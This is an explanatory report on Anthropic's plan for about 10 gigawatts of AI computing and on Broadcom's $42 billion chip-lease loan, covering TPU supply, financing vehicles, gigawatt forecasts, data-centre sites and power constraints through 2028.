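# Anthropic's 10-gigawatt compute plan and Broadcom's $42 billion chip loan

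## Who are the companies, and what chips and contracts are involved?

Broadcom, an American chip company, has agreed to lend up to $42 billion to Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. The loan would pay part of the rent on AI chips that Broadcom supplies. The chips are part of a build-out described as 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), and its stock began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

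Reuters first reported the loan on 1 October 2026, in a story that also ran on the Utah news site KSL as *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The reporters drew on Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders, more than three weeks before Anthropic published it. They put the loan at about a third of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic has committed to a five-year lease of tensor processing units (TPUs). Google designed these AI chips and is the third company in the arrangement, although the loan is between Broadcom and Anthropic.

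### What Anthropic sells, and why it needs chips

Anthropic sells access to Claude, a family of AI models for writing, programming and analysis. Individuals subscribe to an app. Businesses can also connect their own software to a model and pay for input and output text by the token, a fragment of a word. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude on their cloud platforms. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February. It also reported run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of more than $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

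All of those sales use chip time. To train a model, engineers run large amounts of text and other data through thousands of chips, often for weeks, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Serving the model, which engineers call inference, means running the trained model again for every request. Anthropic pays for training before it can sell the model, and its inference bill then grows with use. Traditional software companies could sell another copy of a program at almost no cost, but Anthropic has to find chips before it can serve more demand. When Anthropic announced a computing deal with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, it also raised customers' usage limits.

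Computing is Anthropic's largest operating expense. It came to $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but that $5 billion of short-term computing contracts helped turn an operating profit into a loss of $567 million.

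Besides TPUs, Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and on graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Forlini also lists GPUs from Nvidia's rival AMD and describes software, developed over years, that Anthropic uses to assign each job to a suitable chip. This variety gives the company some protection if one supplier falls short.

### Broadcom, Google and the making of a TPU

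Broadcom sells semiconductors and the software that large organisations use to run their computer systems. It reported quarterly revenue of $29.59 billion on 2 September 2026, up 86% from a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026). Broadcom said on its call that 73% of its AI revenue that quarter came from XPUs, its name for custom AI chips that it designs with a single customer (StatementDog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). These include Google's TPU and Jalapeño, the first custom chip of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. On a call in June, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, mentioned six core AI customers, of whom MarketBeat names Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

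A TPU is a chip specialized for multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of the work of running a neural network, the kind of program that underlies Claude. A GPU can do the same arithmetic and many other kinds of computation, but a TPU may do this work for less money and electricity. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business and was selling the TPUs, gave "price-performance and efficiency" as Anthropic's reason for using more of them.

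Google does not make the chip alone. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* sets out who does what:

- Google owns the architecture, which is the plan of what the chip computes and how, and the software that runs on it.
- Broadcom turns that architecture into a physical layout that a factory can produce. It also supplies the circuits that move data on and off the chip at high speed, the power management and the packaging, which joins the finished silicon to its surroundings.
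- TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates the silicon.

Google sets the overall design of its TPU chips, Broadcom does the detailed engineering, and TSMC manufactures them. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, also does engineering for Google. It works on one version of the eighth-generation TPU, the v8t, while Broadcom works on another, the v8i. On the September call, Broadcom said it had shipped large numbers of the seventh generation, Ironwood, to both Anthropic and Google, and had begun volume shipments of the v8i to Google. The v8i has more memory than Ironwood and moves data faster, and Broadcom describes both chips as suited to inference.

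Anthropic gets TPUs by two routes. Under an October 2025 deal, it uses them as a Google Cloud customer. The second route is an agreement of April 2026. Broadcom told investors that Anthropic would have access to approximately 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity "through Broadcom" from 2027, and it listed this separately from its own long-term agreement to develop and supply TPUs for Google. Broadcom therefore both helps Google make the chip and deals directly with Anthropic as a supplier. According to Tom's Hardware, Broadcom also made Anthropic's use of the new capacity conditional on Anthropic's continued commercial performance.

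### Why the companies count in gigawatts

A gigawatt is a billion watts. It measures the rate at which equipment draws electricity, and the AI industry also uses it to measure computing capacity. TechInformed compares 26 gigawatts to the power use of 20 million American homes, or roughly 770,000 homes per gigawatt. It also cites a 2025 industry estimate that each gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion.

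Electrical power is a steadier unit than the number of chips for a contract that starts in 2027 and runs for years. A Trainium chip, an Nvidia GPU and an Ironwood TPU do different amounts of work, so their combined count means little. Chips also change faster than buildings do. A developer can settle how much power a site will receive years before anyone knows which generation of chip will go inside, and the power connection then limits how much equipment the site can hold.

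In an October 2025 deal, Google Cloud promised Anthropic up to one million TPUs and "well over a gigawatt" of capacity during 2026 (Google Cloud, 2025). If both figures describe the same machines, a rough estimate is that each chip and its share of the supporting equipment use more than a kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater.

Power capacity, however, is a poor measure of computing output. Newer chips generally do more calculations per watt, so a gigawatt of chips installed in 2028 should do more work than a gigawatt installed in 2026. Companies also differ on whether they count the electricity for a whole site, including cooling, or only for the computing equipment.

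### Buying, leasing and renting

A company that buys chips pays for them up front, has to find a building and a power supply for them, and bears the loss when newer models make them less valuable. A company that leases chips pays the owner rent for a fixed term, even if the chips sit idle. A cloud customer pays for computing, either by use or under a commitment that can last for years, while the provider owns or leases the chips and runs the data centre.

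Anthropic has relied mainly on cloud companies, principally Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Between May and October 2026, it also signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Relying on the three cloud companies is awkward because they also invest in Anthropic, buy its products and develop AI products that compete with Claude. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs".

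Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, outside partners secure the land, power and buildings, and manage the data centres once they are running. Anthropic leases the computing equipment from partners for its own use. Forlini describes this as Anthropic essentially setting up its own data centres, which is fair in that Anthropic uses them, but less so given that partners provide them. The programme includes the $125.2 billion TPU lease, a figure that excludes interest.

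### Four financing terms

Someone has to pay for leased chips before the rent comes in. Four corporate finance terms describe how Broadcom and Anthropic have handled this upfront payment.

A convertible note is a loan that can be exchanged for shares in the borrower on terms set in advance. For example, a woman might lend her brother $10,000 to open a café, with the right to take a tenth of the business instead of repayment. Broadcom's convertible note facility is an agreement to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion on request, so Anthropic may never borrow the full sum. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains, based on the contract, that the notes would cover rent Anthropic owes rather than provide it with cash.

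A financing vehicle, or special purpose vehicle, is a company that exists to hold one set of assets and the debt used to buy them. For example, several investors might form a company that borrows money, buys one combine harvester and rents it to one farmer. The vehicles here borrow money, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Because the vehicle owns the hardware, the borrowing appears in its accounts and not in Anthropic's. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, makes this point about the first vehicle.

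A backstop is a promise to cover a lender's loss. For example, a van dealer might promise a bank that if a courier stops paying and the van sells for less than the courier owes, the dealer will cover the difference up to an agreed limit. Broadcom has made this kind of promise to lenders financing Anthropic's chips. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) calls this "residual value support". Residual value is what used equipment is still worth.

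In vendor financing, a seller helps a customer pay for the seller's goods by lending the money or guaranteeing the customer's debts. For example, a furniture shop might let a buyer take a sofa home today and pay for it over two years. The note facility and the backstops are both forms of vendor financing. KSL notes that Nvidia has also used its financial strength to support chip sales in recent years.

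### Chronology

- **23 October 2025.** Google and Anthropic announced the cloud deal for up to one million TPUs. Anthropic valued it at "tens of billions of dollars".
- **31 March 2026.** The note agreement between Broadcom and Anthropic took effect.
- **April 2026.** On 6 April Anthropic, Google and Broadcom announced the agreement for TPU capacity from 2027. During the month Anthropic also deposited cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, in connection with the notes.
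- **Late May 2026.** Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private share sale that valued the company at $965 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for U.S. IPO Amid Race for Public Market Capital*.
- **June 2026.** On 1 June Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration statement that contains the prospectus, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The same month brought the first financing vehicle, with about $35 billion of borrowing, from Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone.
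- **2 September 2026.** Broadcom reported results for the third quarter of its fiscal year, which ends around the start of November.
- **1 October 2026.** Reuters reported the $42 billion agreement.
- **26 October 2026.** Anthropic made its prospectus public in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On the same day Broadcom and four financial firms announced a second vehicle, of $63 billion, for chips with deliveries from 2027.
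- **November 2026.** Anthropic amended the S-1 early in the month to add its third-quarter results. On 17 November, in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it proposed an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.
- **19 November 2026.** Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq. The final offering was larger and dearer than the one proposed two days before, at 980 million shares for $83 each, as reported by Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*. It raised $81.3 billion, by the count in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

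## What does the ten-gigawatt figure count?

On its September earnings call, Broadcom said it expected to deliver 10 gigawatts of computing capacity to Anthropic in 2028 alone. It also expected to deliver 1 gigawatt in 2026 and 5 in 2027, for a total of 16 over the three years. The phrase "10 gigawatts by 2028" sounds like a total, so it understates what Broadcom described. It may still be a fair guess at what Anthropic will receive by then, because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that some of the capacity he had listed might come later.

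### Where the figure comes from

It is unclear who first wrote "10 gigawatts by 2028". The Reuters story on the $42 billion loan, in the version that KSL published, refers only to "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from 2027. Anthropic used the same two words when it announced the agreement in April. By late September, however, four different 10-gigawatt figures were in circulation:

- In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a programme to develop 10 gigawatts of custom chips. Tom's Hardware mentions it in the same article as Anthropic's TPU deal, but Anthropic has no part in it.
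- In June 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic wanted to secure at least 10 gigawatts of data-centre capacity over the next few years. 董, in *紧跟OpenAI！Anthropic拟签1吉瓦算力租约，中期目标剑指10吉瓦*, summarises the story in Chinese. This target was for data centres that Anthropic would lease from developers. Anthropic had signed more than ten letters of intent, for more than 1 gigawatt in all, and could still walk away from any of them.
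- On 2 September, Tan gave his forecast for 2028.
- In mid-September, the New York Times reported that Anthropic had told investors to expect about 5 gigawatts of usable capacity by the end of 2026 and roughly double that by the end of 2027. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn relayed the report in 华尔街见闻's *报道：Anthropic计划年底拥有约5吉瓦可用算力，明年再翻番*. Doubling would give Anthropic about 10 gigawatts, from all suppliers together, as 2028 begins.

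Tan's forecast is the best match, since it has the right supplier, customer and year. The New York Times figure fits the word "by" better because it is a running total, but it includes chips that don't involve Broadcom. When the phrase appears next to the Broadcom loan, someone most likely took Tan's number and changed "in 2028" to "by 2028".

### Broadcom's yearly figures

In Broadcom's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Tan started from "the 1 gigawatt of Ironwood we are deploying in 2026" and said he expected Anthropic to deploy "another 5 gigawatts of TPU version 8i in 2027". For 2028, he had "clear line of sight to deliver an incremental 10 gigawatts". "Another" and "incremental" mean each amount is added to the earlier ones, so the total is 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 gigawatts.

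Analysts on the call checked this reading. Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked whether the 10 gigawatts included Google. Tan had mentioned Google's growth alongside the figure, and StatementDog punctuates the two remarks as one sentence. Tan replied that "10 gigawatts is just for Anthropic". Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein then added up the forecasts for all of Broadcom's custom-chip customers and got roughly 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. He attributed about 15 of the 20 to Anthropic and OpenAI. Tan had given OpenAI a little over 5 gigawatts for that year, which leaves 10 new gigawatts for Anthropic. Tan told Rasgon his addition was right.

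Broadcom's financing plans also suggest a total of 16 gigawatts for Anthropic rather than 10. Amie Thuener, Broadcom's chief financial officer, said that the company's platform with Apollo and Blackstone should support more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. Tan's figures for OpenAI come to at least 6.3 gigawatts over 2027 and 2028. Adding 16 for Anthropic gives about 22 gigawatts, while adding only 10 gives about 16, well below Thuener's figure.

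The 16 gigawatts are less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. Executives use "line of sight" for sales they expect, whether or not the customer has signed for all of them. Tan also spoke of what Broadcom was "deploying" in 2026 but of what it could "deliver" in 2028, and a delivered chip can't be used until it is installed in a powered building. He told Rasgon that customers would take 30 gigawatts over the two years if they could get everything ready, but that Broadcom had assumed less in its revenue forecast.

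Tan's other numbers suggest that Broadcom's revenue forecast assumed far less than 30 gigawatts. He put Broadcom's sales at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the roughly $345 billion of AI revenue that Broadcom forecasts for the two years corresponds to about 12 to 17 gigawatts, around half of the 30. If every customer fell short in the same proportion, Anthropic would get 6 to 9 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028, or 7 to 10 including the 2026 chips. This estimate is rough, because Tan gave the price range as a general guide and Broadcom may well favour its largest customer when supplies run short. Still, it puts 10 gigawatts near the top of what the revenue forecast would cover.

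Tan said he meant fiscal years, and Broadcom's fiscal 2028 ends around the start of November 2028, so chips that arrive in the last two months of 2028 will count towards fiscal 2029. At 10 gigawatts a year, two months of deliveries come to more than 1.5 gigawatts.

### Why the April agreement has two sizes

In April, Broadcom gave a figure of about 3.5 gigawatts, starting in 2027. Two months later, the analyst firm Futurum Group described the deal as one for 5 gigawatts in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Tan's forecast for 2027 was also 5 gigawatts. The public statements do not explain the difference.

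Anthropic may have ordered more. By May its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion, about five times the figure at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic's compute financing, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). A company growing that fast would have had good reason to enlarge an order within weeks. The increase could also be larger than it looks, because Tan's 5 gigawatts are for 2027 alone, while Broadcom's April figure had a starting year but no end year and so may cover several years.

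Alternatively, the two numbers may cover different parts of one deal. Broadcom counted what Anthropic would get "through Broadcom", whereas Futurum Group described an agreement with Google and Broadcom together. Google could be providing the other 1.5 gigawatts through its cloud service. That would explain Futurum Group's figure but not Tan's, because he gave Google's purchases separately.

The companies may also have measured power at different points. A site that draws 5 gigawatts might supply only 3.5 to 3.7 gigawatts to its computers, for reasons explained in the Louisiana example below. But Broadcom would then have had to switch measures between April and September. A larger order fits the facts best, although it remains a guess.

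### Broadcom's part of Anthropic's total capacity

Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Nvidia and others, so its total capacity should be well above what Broadcom supplies. Parekh (2026) projected that total in October in *AI*, an issue of a technology newsletter. The table compares this projection with Tan's figures, all in gigawatts.

| Year | New from Broadcom (fiscal year) | Broadcom running total | All Anthropic capacity |
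|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | – | 1.4 |
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2027 | 5 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 2028 | 10 | 16 | over 15 |

The two sets of numbers conflict. In 2027, Anthropic's total grows by 4.5 gigawatts, less than the 5 that Tan expected from Broadcom alone. By 2028, Broadcom's part is about as large as Anthropic's total. The gap is wider than this because Anthropic should also have about 4 gigawatts from other suppliers at the end of 2026. If it kept those and received everything on Tan's list, it would have about 20 gigawatts at the end of 2028, not counting anything new from Amazon or AMD.

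Timing probably explains some of this, because Parekh writes about data centres that Anthropic is racing to switch on, while Tan was forecasting chip deliveries. Chips that Broadcom ships in the autumn of 2028 may not run until 2029. "Over 15" is also a minimum, so the actual projection could be a few gigawatts higher.

The projection may also leave out capacity that Anthropic has yet to sign for. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Information, puts the deals Anthropic signed in 11 months at 14.8 gigawatts, on top of 1 or 2 gigawatts it had reserved earlier. That is close to Parekh's figure for 2028, but too little to include both 16 gigawatts from Broadcom and up to 5 from Amazon. Unless The Information missed some very large contracts, much of Tan's 10 gigawatts for 2028 was still expected rather than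 contracted in September.

Even signed deals are not always tied to a specific data center. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), a study of Anthropic's electricity use and emissions, starts from a similar total of 15 gigawatts but could match only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of it to particular sites.

Anthropic's prospectus suggests a slower build-out than any of these reports. The version of 2 November forecasts more than 3.5 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and twice as much a year later, according to 金融界's *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦，明年目标翻倍* (2026). The article is a machine-written summary, so its numbers should be treated with some caution. They are technically consistent with the 5 gigawatts that the New York Times reported, since "more than 3.5" could include 5, and companies tend to be careful in a document that investors can sue over. The prospectus might also count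 only the power that reaches the computers. The April agreement also mentions 3.5 gigawatts, but this is a coincidence, because that figure covers TPUs that start to arrive in 2027, while the prospectus figure covers everything Anthropic has running at the end of 2026.

Tan's total of 16 gigawatts is more plausible for 2029 or 2030 than for 2028. 22V Research (2026), which writes for investors, estimates that Broadcom's chips will make up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing by the end of the decade. If 16 gigawatts were 70% of the total, Anthropic would have about 23 gigawatts. Better Data Center Project notes that some analysts expect Anthropic to secure 30 gigawatts by 2030.

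### Agreements by supplier

Anthropic's agreements are hard to compare because some are stated in gigawatts, some in dollars and some in both. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and the companies' announcement also allowed for up to 1 gigawatt of additional capacity. The SpaceX agreement covers more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs at the Colossus data centre for $1.25 billion a month, according to PitchBook (2026). Forkast reports an agreement for 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450 chips, along with an investment by AMD of up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

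| Supplier | Capacity | Dates | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Well over 1 GW | Signed October 2025, for 2026 | Commitment, for up to one million TPUs |
| Google and Broadcom | 3.5 GW or 5 GW | Signed April 2026, from 2027 | Commitment, conditional on Anthropic's commercial performance |
| Broadcom, on Tan's figures | 1 GW, then 5 GW, then 10 GW | Fiscal 2026, 2027 and 2028 | Commitment for 2026; expectation for 2027 and 2028, with leases behind part of it |
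| Amazon | Up to 5 GW | Signed by June 2026 | Commitment to a minimum payment; the rest looks like an option |
| Microsoft | Up to 1 GW, beyond the first $30 billion of capacity | Signed November 2025 | Commitment for the $30 billion; the gigawatt is an upper limit |
| SpaceX (Colossus) | Over 0.3 GW | Until May 2029 | Commitment that either side can end on 90 days' notice |
| AMD | 2 GW | – | Expectation; the firm part is unclear |

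The minimum payments give some idea of how much of the plan is firm. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the minimums that Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. Google's is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. The payments come due only as each company delivers the capacity. Microsoft's minimum is about 50% more than the original $30 billion, so Anthropic has evidently added to that deal.

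*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of other arrangements that could still fall through, because either side may be able to end them or because a supplier must first find money, buildings or permits. It also describes two SpaceX agreements, which together cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can give notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March. PitchBook's 300 megawatts cover only the Colossus deal. If SpaceX charges a similar price per megawatt for the rest of the capacity, the two agreements cover about 750 megawatts.

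Adding up the capacity column gives about 30 gigawatts, but this total counts many of the same chips twice. Tan's 5 gigawatts for 2027 almost certainly include the chips in the April agreement. His 1 gigawatt for 2026 may overlap with the Google Cloud deal for the same year.

Including leases on buildings can also count the same computing capacity twice. Anthropic has a $50 billion agreement with Fluidstack, a data-centre company, and a $45 billion one with Nscale for computing in West Virginia, according to 华尔街见闻. Neither is in the table. The Fluidstack deal carries a risk of double counting. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic is leasing more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems from a financing vehicle and, through Fluidstack, space in five data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. The contracts and lenders are separate, but the TPUs are going into those buildings. Together the contracts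 provide at most 1.43 gigawatts of computing, although they seem to add up to more than 2.4.

### From site power to computing power

One of the five data centres is River Bend in Louisiana, which the energy and computing company Hut 8 is developing. The site can draw 330 megawatts from the grid. Epoch AI lists 245 megawatts of this as critical IT load, the power available to the computers and the network equipment that connects them. The other 85 megawatts cover cooling, electricity lost in transformers and backup systems, and a margin for the hottest days.

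The computers at River Bend therefore get 245 ÷ 330, or about 74%, of the site's power. The same ratio turns 10 gigawatts into two very different amounts:

- If 10 gigawatts is the power of whole sites, the computers get about 7.4 gigawatts.
- If 10 gigawatts is the power of the computers alone, the sites need about 13.5 gigawatts.

Tan's forecast fits the second reading better. He didn't define a gigawatt on the Broadcom call, but he said that newer chips draw more power, so fewer fit into each gigawatt. This suggests he was counting the power of the chips, not of the whole site. By this measure, the 16 gigawatts he listed would need about 21.6 gigawatts of site power. Better Data Center Project equates 9.6 gigawatts with 18% of California's peak electricity demand, so 21.6 gigawatts would be about 40%.

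The ratio at other sites will differ from River Bend's. Data centres in cooler places need less power for cooling, and newer designs may waste less. If the computers got 85% of the power instead of 74%, 16 gigawatts of computing would need just under 19 gigawatts at the sites.

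## Can the chips be installed and powered by 2028?

The chips probably can't all be installed and powered by 2028. Broadcom says it has secured the parts for the chip sales it forecasts through fiscal 2028, so a shortage of finished buildings with enough electricity is likely to be the bigger constraint. Anthropic's publicly named TPU sites have room for about 1.8 gigawatts of computers, while Broadcom expects to have supplied 6 gigawatts by the end of fiscal 2027.

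### From wafer to rack

TSMC makes TPUs on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips. Each finished processor is packaged beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data quickly. The package sits on a substrate, a small board that carries power and signals between it and the rest of the machine. Hock Tan said Broadcom had based its 2028 forecast partly on its supply of HBM, substrates and wafers from the most advanced production lines. A shortage of any one of these can delay a chip.

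Broadcom plans to make substrates at a plant in Singapore from fiscal 2027, which Tan said would address a key part of the shortage. It depends on other companies for wafers and memory. It also has to divide its output among customers. Google was the first to receive the v8i, the chip Anthropic is due to get in 2027, and an analyst on the September call pointed out that Google still says it is short of supply.

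A memory shortage can cause a second delay after the chips leave Broadcom. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to customers, and that the shortage can stop them from using its products. This presumably means the ordinary memory in the surrounding servers, because Broadcom's custom chips already contain memory, and its finance chief blamed the growing amount of it for lower profit margins.

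Manufacturers then mount the chips on boards and install the boards in racks, cabinets that also hold networking, power and cooling equipment. The financing vehicle for Anthropic's first gigawatt buys complete racks.

### Who does what at the data centre

Anthropic Direct splits the remaining work among several companies. At River Bend in Louisiana, Hut 8 secures the land and the grid connection and puts up the building. Fluidstack leases the building from Hut 8 and runs it. Anthropic provides the TPUs, pays Fluidstack for the space and services, and decides what the chips compute.

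Anthropic commits to buildings before chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) quotes the prospectus, which describes a strategy "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator [AI chip] investments". Anthropic arranges computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and a building leased now can take whichever chips are ready when it opens. Chips are therefore less likely to sit in a warehouse, but Anthropic may have an empty building if they are late. The first data centre under this programme opened in 2026.

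Control of the building also affects Broadcom's sales, because whoever provides it might prefer a different chip. On the September call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked how Tan could be sure of orders from Anthropic and OpenAI when other companies, some tied to Nvidia, provided their land, power and buildings. Tan conceded that both labs rely on outside cloud services for now, but said they wanted to run their own data centres as soon as possible. Anthropic Direct is a step towards that.

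### Shipped chips and working chips

Tan expected Broadcom to ship about $350 billion of AI semiconductors over fiscal 2027 and 2028, but said this didn't require customers to have all 30 gigawatts in use by then. StatementDog has him saying that Broadcom "won't" ship $350 billion, but this is evidently a transcription error, since CRN has "will" and the yearly forecasts add up to nearly that amount.

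He returned to one obstacle, the shell, which is the finished building that has to be ready before the racks arrive. He said Broadcom could ship "significantly more" chips but wondered whether customers would deploy them "on a timely basis". Broadcom can generally record a sale once it has delivered the goods, so it could meet its revenue forecast while some of Anthropic's chips still had no building to go in. Its sales figures are therefore a poor guide to how much computing power Anthropic has.

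The first gigawatt, which Tan assigned to 2026, shows signs of such a gap. According to Epoch AI, lenders release the money for it in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. They expected to have paid out around $24 billion of the $34.5 billion by the summer of 2027. If the money keeps pace with the equipment, only about 70% of the first gigawatt will be in place by then. If the payments are also evenly spaced, roughly a third of a gigawatt will be in place at the end of 2026.

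That estimate is rough, and Broadcom may have shipped much more. In September it reported large Ironwood shipments, and it expected to speed up deliveries to Anthropic in the quarter from August to around the start of November. A fair guess is that by late 2026 Broadcom had shipped most of a gigawatt of chips and Anthropic was using well under half a gigawatt.

### The named sites

The five Fluidstack data centres on Epoch AI's list range from 168 to 430 megawatts of computing power. The table includes two of them and two other sites.

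| Site | Developer | Computing power | Chips | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | TPUs | April to June 2027 |
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | TPUs | One building at a time |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | TeraWulf | About 401 MW | Probably TPUs | Late 2027 to early 2028 |
| Monarch, West Virginia (first building) | Nscale | About 460 MW | Nvidia GPUs | Late 2027 |

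River Bend has the earliest firm date. Parekh reports that Hut 8 launched the campus in October 2026, at an event attended by Anthropic's head of compute, and hopes to expand it to a gigawatt. The Kentucky agreement is a 20-year lease between a TeraWulf subsidiary and Anthropic, without Fluidstack as an intermediary. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that TeraWulf disclosed the agreement in July 2026. Monarch won't house the TPUs, because Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* reports that Nscale is filling the first building with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

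The five Fluidstack sites (1,428 megawatts) and Hawesville have a combined capacity of 1,829 megawatts. The racks for the first gigawatt are going into the Fluidstack buildings, which leaves about 0.8 gigawatts for the 5 gigawatts of v8i chips that Tan expects Anthropic to deploy in 2027. Less may be available that year, because part of Hawesville may not open until 2028. Anthropic would need more than 4 gigawatts of capacity elsewhere.

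Some of the capacity missing from the table surely exists. Google may house part of the TPU capacity in its own data centres, and Anthropic doesn't announce every lease. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, with start dates between 2026 and 2028, though that figure probably includes chips as well as buildings. Parekh mentions a $9 billion computing deal with Riot Platforms, a bitcoin miner, and talks with Stream Data Centers about leasing up to a gigawatt. Better Data Center Project could identify sites for at least 5.9 gigawatts, so the table is far from a complete list of Anthropic's sites. But many of the sites not in the table will hold chips from Amazon or Nvidia.

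The required pace is a stronger reason for doubt. Anthropic's partners would have to open the equivalent of a River Bend every 18 days to install 5 gigawatts in 2027, and every nine days to install the 10 gigawatts in 2028.

Many sites can be built at once, which Epoch AI gives as a reason for using several developers. Equipment makers are also speeding up the work. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, ships factory-assembled bundles that its chief executive says halve the usual installation time. But at Hawesville, the time from lease to opening is still about 17 to 20 months. At that pace, to open by the end of 2028, a building needs a signed lease by about the middle of 2027. If Anthropic hasn't announced several more gigawatts of sites by then, it won't be able to add 10 gigawatts in 2028.

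### Power and local opposition

A developer who already has a large grid connection can skip one of the slowest steps. This is why Anthropic's landlords include bitcoin miners. Parekh writes that the miners hold power rights at sites such as old aluminium smelters and failed hydrogen projects, which the big cloud companies had missed or turned down. Some analysts suggest that data centres could connect sooner if they agreed to switch off during the few hours a year when electricity demand peaks.

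The prospectus describes other planned sites that will generate their own electricity from gas, and *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026) reports that Anthropic is relying on gas for its build-out. Anthropic bears the fuel costs, with no cap. Some power and data-centre agreements last 20 years, four times as long as the Broadcom equipment leases, so Anthropic will still be paying for the power after several generations of chips have been replaced. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-centre provider's power contract.

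Expensive electricity would hurt Anthropic less than a delay. Tan estimated that an AI lab could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so that is about $3,400 of revenue per megawatt-hour. Wholesale electricity typically costs around $50 per megawatt-hour. Tan sells the chips and has reason to be optimistic, but electricity would still cost little compared with revenue if the lab earned half his estimate.

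Money is less useful for overcoming local opposition to data centres. In a Gallup poll published in May 2026, 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and nearly half were strongly opposed. CNBC reported in August that Anthropic was expected to list this backlash as a risk in its prospectus, according to 杨's *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*. Potential investors had repeatedly asked its finance chief, Krishna Rao, how slower construction would affect the business. Also in August, Pennsylvania's governor signed an order setting strict standards for data centres. None of the four sites in the table is in Pennsylvania, but similar rules elsewhere could lengthen the 17 to 20 months that Hawesville needs.

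A common complaint about data centres is that they raise electricity prices. According to the prospectus, Anthropic has promised to cover any increases its data centres cause for consumers, including the cost of the grid equipment needed to supply them. Customers already want more computing than Anthropic can provide, according to the same document, and the company has underestimated its needs before. Anthropic would therefore lose sales from the first day that a building was late.

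### Who pays if the building is late

If a building is late, the developer bears much of the cost. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when TeraWulf delivers it. Until then, TeraWulf is bound by its promise to finish the work, and the project owes about $21 million of interest a month on $3.2 billion of debt at 7.75%. Epoch AI's analyst thinks lenders set the rate that high partly because construction might run late.

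If racks arrive before they can be powered, who pays for the delay depends on when rent begins, which Epoch AI's account of the five-year lease doesn't specify. Anthropic pays for idle racks if rent begins on delivery. If rent begins only when the racks are switched on, the financing vehicle owes its lenders interest but has no rent to pay it with. Rent starting on delivery seems more likely, because the vehicle has no other business and its lenders release their money when the racks arrive.

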